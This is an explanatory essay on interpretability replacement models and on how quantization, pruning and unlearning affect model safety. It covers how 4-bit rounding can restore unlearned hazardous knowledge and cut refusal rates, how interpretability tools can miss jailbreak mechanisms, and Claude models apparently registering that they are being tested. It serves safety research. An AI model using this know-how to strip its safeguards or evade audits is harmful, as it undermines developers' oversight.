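The usual argument for transfer doesn't require the replacement to be accurate everywhere. Researchers use it to propose a mechanism and then test the proposal on the original model. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, take an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku as their example. Anthropic researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". Written out as premises, the argument is:

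1. In the replacement, features for Texas become active and raise the score of "Austin".
2. If the original works in the same way, exchanging Texas for California in its activations should change the answer to "Sacramento".
3. The researchers made this exchange in the original, and it answered "Sacramento".
4. A wrong account of the mechanism would probably not have predicted that answer.

So the original model probably represents the state as an intermediate step in finding the capital, at least for this prompt. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its strongest evidence grades only to claims about features that have this kind of support, an intervention and a measured change in behaviour.

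If feature A feeds feature B directly and attention stays frozen, weakening A will almost certainly weaken B, because fixed weights connect them. *Circuit Tracing* therefore treats the later effects, on the final answer and on a feature C that depends on B, as the real test. These predictions are sometimes only partly right. When Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a final digit of 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final digit of 9 should have given 92, as if the model had added 6 and 6, but it gave 91.

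The researchers also had some freedom in designing the tests. They usually changed several features at once, tried different ranges of layers and kept the range with the largest effect. Setting a feature to zero often had too little effect, so they set it to a negative multiple of its normal activation. In a test on acronyms, reversing one feature had only a minor effect, and they had to set it to minus five times its normal activation to get a clear one. Each of these choices makes it easier to confirm a proposed mechanism.

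The researchers also ran broader tests that left them less room for choice. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. The graph's ranking of influences had a correlation of 0.72 with the ranking of measured effects, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In another test, they made the same change to the activations of the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they differed considerably more after further layers, especially in size. Claims about how one step affects the next are therefore safer than claims about a long chain of steps.

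### What a successful intervention leaves open

The Dallas experiment shows that a direction in the original model's activations can affect the answer as predicted. It doesn't show that this is the only route to the answer, or that the model takes the same route on other prompts. The researchers tested their own installation of the model, so if a provider serves it at lower precision, the feature and its effect need checking again.

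The method misses some mechanisms because it freezes attention, both in the graph and in the interventions. *Circuit Tracing* gives the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows the letter B passing from the correct option to the answer, but not how the model selected 1945 as correct.

Error terms can hide even more. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for a program that searches for passwords. Almost every node on the words of the request was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what caused the refusal. Transcoders tend to fit unusual text badly, including the text of many jailbreaks.

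The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. In Haiku, information about a known person or topic suppresses "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents an answer, an analyst has to find out why these features stayed off, but they don't appear in the graph. A jailbreak that works by keeping a refusal feature inactive would be hard to explain for the same reason.

Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out real steps. If the original model computes B from A in one layer and C from B in the next, a transcoder feature for A can write both B and C directly. Every output then matches, although the step from B to C is missing. The training objective penalizes this shortcut only lightly, because writing equally strongly to two layers multiplies the length of a feature's outgoing weights by only √2, whereas a second active feature adds its own penalty. Changing B would expose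 the mistake, because C would change in the original but not in the replacement. *Circuit Tracing* describes a possible case in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark seem to reinforce each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph doesn't show this.

A successful intervention is thus much better evidence that a mechanism exists than that it is the only one. An analyst who finds a route to refusal in a graph can reasonably report it, but can't conclude from the same graph that the model has no route to a harmful answer.

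### Can matching behaviour establish matching computation?

Šekrst and Geld compare a replacement model to a laboratory animal that stands in for another species. Conclusions drawn from the replacement depend on its similarity to the original, which researchers often assume and seldom test. This is again the problem of identifiability, because a replacement may match the original in every test even if its readable parts correspond to nothing in the original.

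They concede that interventions are a partly independent test of the replacement. In the Dallas case, the original model itself answered "Sacramento" after the intervention, and a misleading replacement would tend to predict effects that then failed to appear. They think this reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the features that the researchers manipulated still came from the transcoder.

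Their objection is strongest against fidelity scores that compare only final outputs. *Circuit Tracing* uses a stricter test: its transcoders have to match every MLP's output, and the researchers also compare how the replacement and the original model respond to changes. But it accepts the underlying point that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might compute a different function on other inputs.

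Natural language autoencoders, the main subject of their paper, have less of this protection. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a short English description, and a second, shortened copy turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces ‖h − ĥ‖², and versions for several Claude models recover about 60–80% of the variance. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can pass this reconstruction test by identifying the activation without explaining it, just as a shelf mark is enough to find a book but doesn't describe its plot.

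Interventions help here too, but they confirm less than the descriptions suggest. In one experiment, a description indicated that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". Researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to Claude's own activations. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, so that difference influences the rhyme.

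Other descriptions suggest that a model believes someone is testing it, and their frequency changes as expected when researchers make a prompt more or less realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that merely registered artificial formatting would change in the same way. The evidence supports the claim that something in the model distinguishes tests from real use, but it doesn't establish that this is a belief.

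### Readings that change with a synonym

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examine whether a replacement stays accurate when someone rewords a prompt. In their opening example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features for the biological meaning of "culture". After a slight rewording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

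They tested sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five models. For each prompt, they compared the 20 strongest features before and after rewording, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. An index of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features stayed the same. These are averages over layers for some of the models:

| Model and replacement | One synonym | All content words | Rewritten sentence |
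|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

A change in features does not by itself mean that the replacement is wrong, because the original may also process the new wording differently. Stable features prove nothing either. As Ladner and Althoff observe, a replacement that always displayed the same harmless features would be perfectly stable and useless. They therefore define fidelity separately. A transcoder is δ-equivalent to its MLP on a set of activations if

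‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in the set

where TC is the transcoder and ‖·‖∞ is the largest difference in any single output number. For a sparse autoencoder, h itself takes the place of MLP(h). The set is a continuous region around the activations that the reworded prompts produce. A verifier of the kind described earlier proves an upper limit on the smallest possible δ, and a search for bad cases gives a lower limit.

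In GPT-2, both limits rise in later layers, so weakness in the verifier does not fully explain the growing error. For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1, δ is below 1, but rewording the prompt changes the original model's activations by similar amounts. An error of that size could hide the effect an auditor is looking for. Adding error terms would correct the output for each prompt but leave the displayed features unchanged, so any misleading interpretation of them would remain.

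Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 to keep the proven limit small. This lowered the limit by about 90% and the average number of active features by 81%, to 13.9. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that the feature survives rewording. They attribute this largely to GPT-2 itself, whose top prediction changed for 21% of the prompts in which they replaced a single word with a synonym.

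The guarantee applies to each layer separately rather than to the whole model, because the verifier can't yet follow a set of prompts through all the layers. Ladner and Althoff build a region for each layer, and a new wording might produce activations outside that region. A small δ also limits only the reconstruction error and doesn't determine a unique set of features.

### More faithful replacements

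One way to improve fidelity is to change the form of the replacement. When a transcoder feature is active, it can only add more or less of a fixed vector to each output. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, used units that apply a whole linear map to the input when they are active:

f(x) = Σ φ(e_t · x − b_t) · U_t V_t x

The first factor determines whether unit t is active, and U_t V_t is its linear map. In preliminary experiments on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, even the smallest of these mixtures had lower reconstruction error than transcoders with the same number of active units trained with 1,024 times as much computation. On the 18-layer research model, the mixtures' Jacobians also matched the original MLP's more closely than the transcoders' did. The match got worse as transcoders grew but was more stable for the mixtures.

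Another way is to replace less. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, model only what further training changed. They compared ordinary "base" models with versions trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. In the replacement, each MLP comes from the base model, and a transcoder T running beside it supplies the difference:

new residual stream = h + MLP_base(h) + T(h)

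All other parts come from the reasoning model. The training objective rewards matching outputs and internal activations. It also includes a "bridging" test, which passes activations from one model into the remaining layers of the other and penalises any change in the predictions.

Hu and colleagues studied a pair of models with 7 billion parameters. They measured how often the most probable next token differed from the reasoning model's, using 5 million tokens that the reasoning model had written.

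| Version | Different top token |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| With adapters, 0.1 active features per token | 13.6% |
| With adapters, 10 active features per token | 9.2% |
| With retrained MLPs instead of adapters | 8.5% |

The retrained MLPs show roughly how closely any version could match the reasoning model with the available training data, which came from a different reasoning model. These rates are not comparable with the 50% agreement in *Circuit Tracing*, because this text includes many easy tokens, and even the base model agrees with the reasoning model 61% of the time. But the adapter versions remain coherent over thousands of tokens. For a 32-billion-parameter pair, where the training data matched the reasoning model, they come close to that model's accuracy on test questions.

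Hu and colleagues also traced hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 features, or 2.5% of those in the 7B adapter. Removing these features from the adapter more than halved the length of its replies, with no loss of accuracy on three of four sets of questions. When they suppressed the same features in the original reasoning model, its replies also became shorter, but its accuracy fell slightly. The finding about length therefore transferred, but the finding that accuracy was mostly unaffected transferred only approximately.

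Much of the adapters' fidelity comes from the base model's MLPs, which are as hard to interpret as before. The adapters can show what reasoning training added, but a dangerous behaviour that the base model already had could pass through those MLPs without activating any adapter feature.

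## How quantization changes safety behaviour

Developers round a model's weights so that they can deploy it on much cheaper hardware, whereas researchers build replacement models to study them. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. People then use the rounded version, even if the safety tests covered only the original.

### Rounding to a grid

Quantization rounds weights to a grid of evenly spaced values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give a common formula for the step Δ between these values, for a group of weights stored with N bits each:

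Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

The step Δ depends on the largest weight in the group. If that weight is 0.8, the step is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. At 4 bits, every weight between 0.35 and 0.45 becomes 0.4. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.41 to 0.43, its 4-bit value is still 0.4.

| Weight before and after fine-tuning | At 4 bits | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 → 0.43 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.4125 → 0.43125 |
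| 0.44 → 0.46 | 0.4 → 0.5 | 0.4375 → 0.4625 |

When weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, a weight that moves from 0.44 to 0.46 rounds to 0.5 instead of 0.4, so a change of 0.02 becomes a change of 0.1. If the weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, a change of 0.02 moves one weight in five across a boundary, while a change of 0.0002 moves only one in 500.

INT8 and INT4 are 8-bit and 4-bit integer formats, and the simplest way to convert a model to them is to round each weight to the nearest value the format can represent. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the ones not yet rounded to compensate for the error. AWQ rescales the weights before rounding so that those with the most effect on the layer's output lose the least precision. Both methods need calibration data, a small sample of text used to estimate which errors matter. GGUF is a file format for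 llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. Its variants have names such as Q8_0, Q5_K_M and Q2_K, where the number after the Q is roughly the number of bits per weight. Some other methods also round the activations, which saves more computation but adds more error.

### Knowledge that returns at 4 bits

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge, such as private data or hazardous information, without training the model again from the start. Typical methods minimise

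L_forget + α · L_retain

The first term penalises the model for reproducing the unwanted material, and the second protects its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues tested such methods on models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, asking them to continue passages and answer questions about the content. With methods that protect other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision, and 83% when the same weights were rounded to 4 bits. For one method, the figure rose from 13% to 89% on the novels.

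This happens because unlearning changes the weights very little. Researchers use low learning rates to avoid damaging the model. Peak rates in three common unlearning benchmarks range from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁴ in the training of Llama 3 8B. Most weights therefore still round to the same 4-bit value, and the 4-bit version of the unlearned model is almost the same as the 4-bit version of the original. At 8 bits, the step between values is 16 times smaller, so quantization can often preserve the change, as Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*.

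The finding that the model had lost most of this material held for the 16-bit weights but did not transfer to the 4-bit weights, which anyone could make from them in minutes without knowing what the developer had removed.

The failure comes from small updates, however, and not from unlearning as such. Abitante and colleagues freeze the original weights W and train only two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product they add to W before rounding:

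W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

Here r is the width of the narrow matrices and α sets the size of the update. Training so few numbers makes it possible to use learning rates of about 10⁻⁴ without ruining the model, and the larger changes move more weights across rounding boundaries. On Llama 2 7B, the forgetting survived 4-bit quantization. One method also scored higher than ordinary unlearning on related questions that the model should still answer (58.1 versus 50.2).

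Other recent methods also hold up fairly well. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery of knowledge at 8 or 4 bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a partial recovery on news articles, where one score for remembered content rose from 19.4 to 28.8 at 4 bits. But a 4-bit model trained without those articles scored 35.4, so a score of 28.8 is not evidence that the unlearned model still remembered them.

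Developers can look for the problem without test prompts by comparing the rounded weights before and after unlearning. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) uses a rougher measure for a small Llama model, the share of weight updates that are at least half a rounding step. With a step of 0.1, a weight that moves from 0.36 to 0.41 meets this criterion but still rounds to 0.4. A weight that moves from 0.44 to 0.46 doesn't meet it, but its rounded value changes from 0.4 to 0.5.

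### Fewer refusals at the same quality

Models learn to refuse through fine-tuning too, so rounding could weaken refusals in the same way. This has to be tested, but developers often measure a quantized model's general quality first and its safety later, if at all. Kadadekar (2026) tested whether good quality scores justify skipping the safety tests in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*.

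The audit covers 51 combinations of model and format. Kadadekar tested six models from four families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, in up to seven GGUF precisions, along with 11 versions quantized to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ. The quality tests covered tasks such as summarization and coding, and used measures including BERTScore, which estimates how close a reply is in meaning to a reference answer. The safety tests covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias. Kadadekar compared each version with the same model at 16 bits, or at the highest precision available.

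A version counts as a "hidden danger" if its quality falls by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10. Nine versions met this definition:

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
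| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |

A tenth version, Mistral 7B at Q2_K, narrowly missed meeting the definition because its quality fell by 2.12 points. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, AWQ and GPTQ reduced both quality and safety, so a quality check would have caught both versions.

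All the refusal changes in the table are multiples of 1/220, which suggests that each rate comes from 220 prompts. Two independent samples of that size from a model that refuses half of all requests would differ by more than 9 points about one time in 20. Chance might explain the falls of 12 points, since they are not far above this and are among the largest of 45 comparisons, but it cannot explain falls of 55 to 68 points.

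The quantization formats differ sharply in how they affect safety behaviour. For the refusal changes in the next table, Kadadekar used the language model Gemma 3 12B as a judge.

| Format | Versions compared | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.60 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.18 |
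| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.36 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 51.36 |

Q4_K_M and GGUF formats with 5 bits or more barely changed refusals, although one of the six Q4_K_M versions failed the audit's other checks. AWQ and GPTQ changed refusals much more, but they use about as many bits as Q4_K_M, so the number of bits cannot explain the difference.

Either the rounding method or the software may be responsible. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in llama.cpp and the AWQ and GPTQ versions in two other programs, and the baselines seem to belong to the GGUF series. Programs can differ in the markers they place around a user's request, and a chat model may refuse less often when the markers it learned in training are missing. Running the unrounded weights in the same software as the AWQ and GPTQ versions and counting the refusals would help separate the two causes, but Kadadekar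 reports no such control.

### Unchanged probes

Kadadekar also looked for internal signs of the lost refusals in the AWQ and GPTQ versions. One test compared each version's refusal direction with the original model's. Researchers usually find this direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones. The cosine similarity between the two directions stayed above 0.97 in every version, even where refusals had fallen by 68 points.

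The cosine doesn't measure the lengths of the two directions. If rounding shrank the gap between harmful and harmless prompts from 10 units to 3, the cosine could still be 1, but later layers might receive too weak a signal to produce a refusal. An auditor who checked only the direction would conclude that the refusal mechanism was intact. Changes in the cosine also need to be compared with those that noise alone would cause.

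Three other probes were no better at identifying the dangerous versions. Neither the spread of the model's probabilities for the first token nor measures of its confidence distinguished them from harmless versions. The third probe measured rounding error in neurons that respond very differently to harmful and harmless prompts. The error was 1.39 times as large in these neurons as in others, but the ratio was similar in the dangerous and harmless versions.

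The probes showed little change between each quantized version and the unrounded weights, which were loaded through similar software. Rounding may have damaged something the probes don't measure. Or much of the fall in refusals may have come from something other than rounding, such as different formatting of the requests, which would be expected to have little effect on this comparison.

### How far the audit's scores can be trusted

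An 8-point increase in BERTScore is suspicious because rounding adds errors, so it is unlikely to make a small model that much better at summarizing texts or answering questions. The score may have risen because the replies changed in length or format. If so, BERTScore is an even worse safety check, and there is also less reason to believe that these versions kept their quality.

The refusal scores also depend on how refusals are counted. The audit uses both phrase matching and the judge, and for one version of Mistral 7B the two rates differ by 65 points. The 13.64-point fall for Llama 3.2 1B at Q3_K_S apparently comes from phrase matching, because the judge found no change above 8.18 points for any model in that format. By the judge's count, this version would not meet the 10-point threshold. For AWQ and GPTQ, the judge also found changes of more than 50 points.

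As a check on the judge, Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with it on 89.9%. None of the ten dangerous or nearly dangerous versions changed category. However, two language models can make the same mistakes, and no people rated the replies. The tests also covered only English and single requests.

Kadadekar also argues against using quality as a guide to safety because, for each of 36 pairs of a quality measure and a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some of the six models and negative in others. This evidence is weaker than it looks. If quality and safety were unrelated, a pair's correlation would have the same sign in all six models only one time in 32, so chance alone would produce mixed signs in nearly all the pairs. The result still gives no reason to trust quality as a guide to safety, but it doesn't show that the relationship reverses between models.

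In the audit, Kadadekar proposes an early-warning score based on how refusals are worded. As refusals became rarer, their opening phrases became more varied and the remaining refusals grew longer. A threshold on the combined score flagged all ten versions and left 23 of 45 in a low-risk group. Kadadekar chose the features and thresholds using these same versions, so the score may do worse elsewhere. Calculating the score also requires replies to harmful requests, and anyone who has those can count the refusals directly.

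Perplexity has a similar weakness as a stand-in for safety. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) rounded the weights and activations of Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits and tested it on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. Before rounding, the chat model scored 62.6 with a perplexity of 7.23. The pre-trained model it came from scored only 50.3 despite a better perplexity of 6.14, so a developer choosing by perplexity alone would pick the model without safety training.

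Among the existing rounding methods that Wee and colleagues tested, lower perplexity went with higher safety scores. The best method had a perplexity of 8.29 and a safety score of 57.5. They then adjusted the rounding to keep the quantized model's predictions close to the chat model's and away from the pre-trained model's. This raised the safety score to 60.1, although perplexity rose slightly to 8.41. Perplexity seems to reflect general damage well but not differences specific to safety training.

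### Compliance, chance and nonsense

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) ran eight-bit and four-bit versions of Qwen3-4B on 300-item tests with free-text answers. A language model judged the answers.

| Version | Follows explicit instructions | Answers ordinary requests well | Complies with deceptive requests | Complies with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 83.33% | 66.00% | 42.67% | 14.67% |
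| INT8 | 80.33% | 62.67% | 47.00% | 13.33% |
| AWQ | 77.67% | 62.33% | 45.33% | 11.00% |
| INT4 | 82.33% | 57.67% | 53.67% | 19.00% |

At INT4, compliance with deceptive requests rose by 11 points and compliance with harmful requests by 4.3 points. The standard error of a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n independent items, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For deceptive requests, the standard error is 4.1 points, so the 95% interval is about 3 to 19 points. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, though it is the largest of the table's 12 comparisons with the original. For harmful requests, the interval is about −2 to 10 points, so the data are compatible with no change. Both versions answered the same items, so comparing their replies item by item could give a more precise result.

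Agnihotri and colleagues use the term "jagged robustness" for this uneven effect on different abilities. They suggest that rounding does more harm on subtle tasks, such as recognising a morally ambiguous request for deception, than on openly harmful ones. The two increases differ by 6.7 points, but the sampling error of that difference is about 10 points, so it could be due to chance. Multiple-choice tests on the same model showed no clear gap between safety and general ability. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, hardly changed, while accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.4 points at INT4.

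The smaller Qwen3-1.7B showed an apparently much stronger effect at INT4, but many of its replies also became incoherent. It complied with 77.6% of 450 harmful requests, up from 56.7%. Agnihotri and colleagues marked a reply as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats, and the share of such replies rose from 3% to 42%. In one example, the model responded to a request for an insult with a loop of sentences about "insinuating".

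The judge counted many of these incoherent replies as harmful. Only 58% of the INT4 replies were coherent, but 77.6% were judged compliant, so at least 19.6% of all replies were both incoherent and judged compliant. That is nearly half of the incoherent replies. If the judge counted every incoherent reply as compliant, the compliance rate among coherent replies would be 61%, not much above the original model's 57%. Some repetitive replies may still contain harmful content, so the true increase could be larger.

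*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) contains an extreme case of the same error. After SmoothQuant, a method that rounds weights and activations to 8 bits, Gemma 7B produced only invalid or irrelevant text. On two sets of harmful requests, automatic classifiers rated 100% of these replies as harmful, up from 5% and 9%. On two fairness tests, the broken model scored better than the original. Unless nonsense is counted separately, these scores make the model look both extremely dangerous and less biased. Al Hakim and colleagues excluded it from their later analysis.

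### Model family, method and calibration

Even among models that still write coherently, the safest format for one can be a poor choice for another. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) tested 66 quantized versions of four models on four safety benchmarks, including a set of 1,067 difficult questions for which people rated the models' answers. No method was best across models, precisions and tests. Among the 4-bit methods, QUIK preserved the safety of Llama 3.1 8B best but did badly on Mistral 7B, while AWQ was strongest on Mistral but showed weaknesses on Llama.

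Studies also disagree about training-aware quantization, which simulates or includes rounding during training so that the weights can adapt. Kharinaev and colleagues found that these methods did worse on safety than rounding after training, while *Q-resafe* (2025) reports larger safety losses from rounding after training. Each category covers many methods, and the results of training-aware methods also depend on the training data, because even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. According to *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning*, quantized models lose their safety training more easily during fine-tuning than full-precision models do.

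Changing the calibration data can affect a quantized model as much as changing the format. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) used GPTQ to quantize five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, usually calibrating on 128 samples of Wikipedia text. When they calibrated on medical exam questions instead, keeping the method and number of bits the same, the 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on one medical exam fell from 53% to 27%, about the level of guessing among four answers. They did not repeat their refusal test with the new calibration data, so its effect on safety is unknown.

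In Twagirayezu and Mitra's tests, 8-bit GPTQ with the usual calibration changed the results little. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5 7B refused 30.7% of 450 harmful medical requests, down from 37.3%. They report this as a 17.8% loss relative to the original rate. The drop is 6.6 percentage points, with a sampling error of about 6 points. Refusal rates varied much more between models, from 10% to 75% before quantization, so the choice of medical model would affect refusals more than the choice of precision.

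They also conclude that accuracy doesn't indicate safety, since the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B barely fell. The conclusion is plausible, but some of their accuracy scores are too low to test it. Llama scored 18% on a second exam with four possible answers per question, which is below chance, and another model scored 50% on a yes-or-no task, which is equal to chance. A model that already scores no better than chance has little accuracy left to lose. Their most alarming figure, a relative drop of 26.8% for Qwen on medical emergencies, comes from only 19 conversations, and they call it preliminary.

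### Size, question type and language

Quantization seems to harm smaller models more. In Kadadekar's audit, AWQ and GPTQ lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3.2 by 62 to 68 points at 1 billion parameters and by 21 to 23 points at 3 billion. Agnihotri and colleagues saw coherence collapse in the 1.7B model but not in the 4B model. Each comparison covers only two sizes. Neither these two studies nor the clinical and fairness studies include models above about 8 billion parameters, so they give little evidence about the largest open models.

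The measured effect of quantization on safety can depend on the question format. Al Hakim and colleagues found that GPTQ reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, from 76.5% to 34.7%. On a set of harmful requests with free-text answers, the share of harmful replies rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%. A multiple-choice score can fall sharply because the model has become bad at choosing among lettered answers, even if it still refuses harmful requests.

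A benchmark can also miss a real loss of safety. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a version of Llama that had been deliberately modified not to refuse requests. Their multiple-choice benchmark could not distinguish it from the normal model, although its free-text responses were clearly less safe. Knowing which action is safe and declining a dangerous request are different abilities, so a stable multiple-choice score does not show that a quantized model still refuses dangerous requests.

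Testing only in English can miss larger safety losses in other languages. When Al Hakim and colleagues applied GPTQ to Llama, the share of safe replies to harmful requests fell from 83.3% to 78.7% in English, from 15.2% to 6.9% in Korean and from 31.9% to 15.3% in Arabic. The test counted nonsense replies separately, so the fall in safe replies may reflect more nonsense as well as more harmful content. AWQ had a similar but weaker effect.

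The fairness results are less clear. On an English test of whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to their opposites, Llama did so 65.1% of the time before quantization and 64.3% to 66.1% afterwards, depending on the method. On a test of bias in recognising toxic comments, Gemma's score fell from 0.487 to 0.412 with AWQ, but guessing would score 0.5, so the model was no better than guessing even before quantization.

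Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that quantization methods that set the grid at run time are more stable than those that fix it in advance. But the run-time methods they tested used 8 bits, while GPTQ and AWQ, which fix the grid in advance, used 4. SmoothQuant also fixes its grid in advance but uses 8 bits, and it was almost as stable as the run-time methods on Llama and Qwen, so precision may explain much of the difference.

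They also tried to prevent the losses by estimating which weights matter most for safety and fairness and keeping 60% of all weights at 16 bits. With the rest at 4 bits, this averages 11.2 bits per weight, which gives up much of the memory saving. In Arabic, the share of safe replies from Llama rose to 89.1%, compared with 31.9% for the original and 24.7% for ordinary AWQ. Although the protected version is safer on this test, its score is further from the original's than ordinary AWQ's is, so a developer could not use the original's score to describe it.

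## What pruning and distillation preserve

Quantization keeps every weight in rounded form, pruning keeps only some of the original weights, and distillation may keep none of them.

### Choosing which weights to remove

Unstructured pruning can set any individual weight to zero. The remaining weights are scattered, so the network runs only slightly faster on ordinary hardware. Semi-structured pruning removes weights in a fixed pattern. The most common pattern, 2:4, removes two of every four neighbouring weights, which Nvidia's chips can use to run the network faster. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers, and leaves a smaller network that any hardware can run.

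The simplest way to choose is by magnitude, which removes the weights closest to zero. A popular alternative called Wanda also considers how large each weight's input usually is. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, give both scores for the weight W_ij that connects input j to output i:

magnitude: S_ij = |W_ij|

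Wanda: S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

Here ‖X_j‖ is the size of input j over a small sample of calibration text. With a 2:4 pattern, the two methods can remove different weights from the same group of four:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Size of its input | 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Magnitude score | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Wanda score | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

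Magnitude pruning removes the second and fourth weights. Wanda removes the third and fourth, and keeps the second because its large input makes its contribution the largest. A third method, SparseGPT, also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the ones it removes.

Developers can choose which whole layers to remove using a score called Block Influence, which is one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output. A layer that barely changes the direction of the residual stream scores near zero, so developers remove it first.

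None of these scores measures safety. Calibration text often comes from Wikipedia or general web pages, so a weight that matters mainly for refusing harmful requests may look unimportant.

### Steady accuracy and concentrated errors

Pruning an image classifier can leave its overall accuracy almost unchanged while damaging its performance on particular inputs. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of magnitude pruning on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They tested whether accuracy on each class had changed by more or less than overall accuracy. They also counted how many of the 50,000 test images had a different most common answer among the pruned networks than among the unpruned ones.

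| Version | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | Images with a different usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Rounded to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

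Pruning 70% of the weights lowered overall accuracy by only 1.7 points, but accuracy on more than a third of the classes changed significantly relative to the average. The average loss among classes that got worse was larger than the average gain among classes that improved.

The smallest numbers in the table are probably mostly noise. Hooker and colleagues used a 5% significance threshold, so about 50 of 1,000 classes would pass by chance. Rounding to 16 bits hardly changes a network, but the networks' usual answer still differed on 2,019 images, and many of these disagreements may reflect differences between training runs. The pruned networks also started from their own random weights and lost connections gradually during training, so the experiment compares groups of networks rather than one set of weights before and after pruning.

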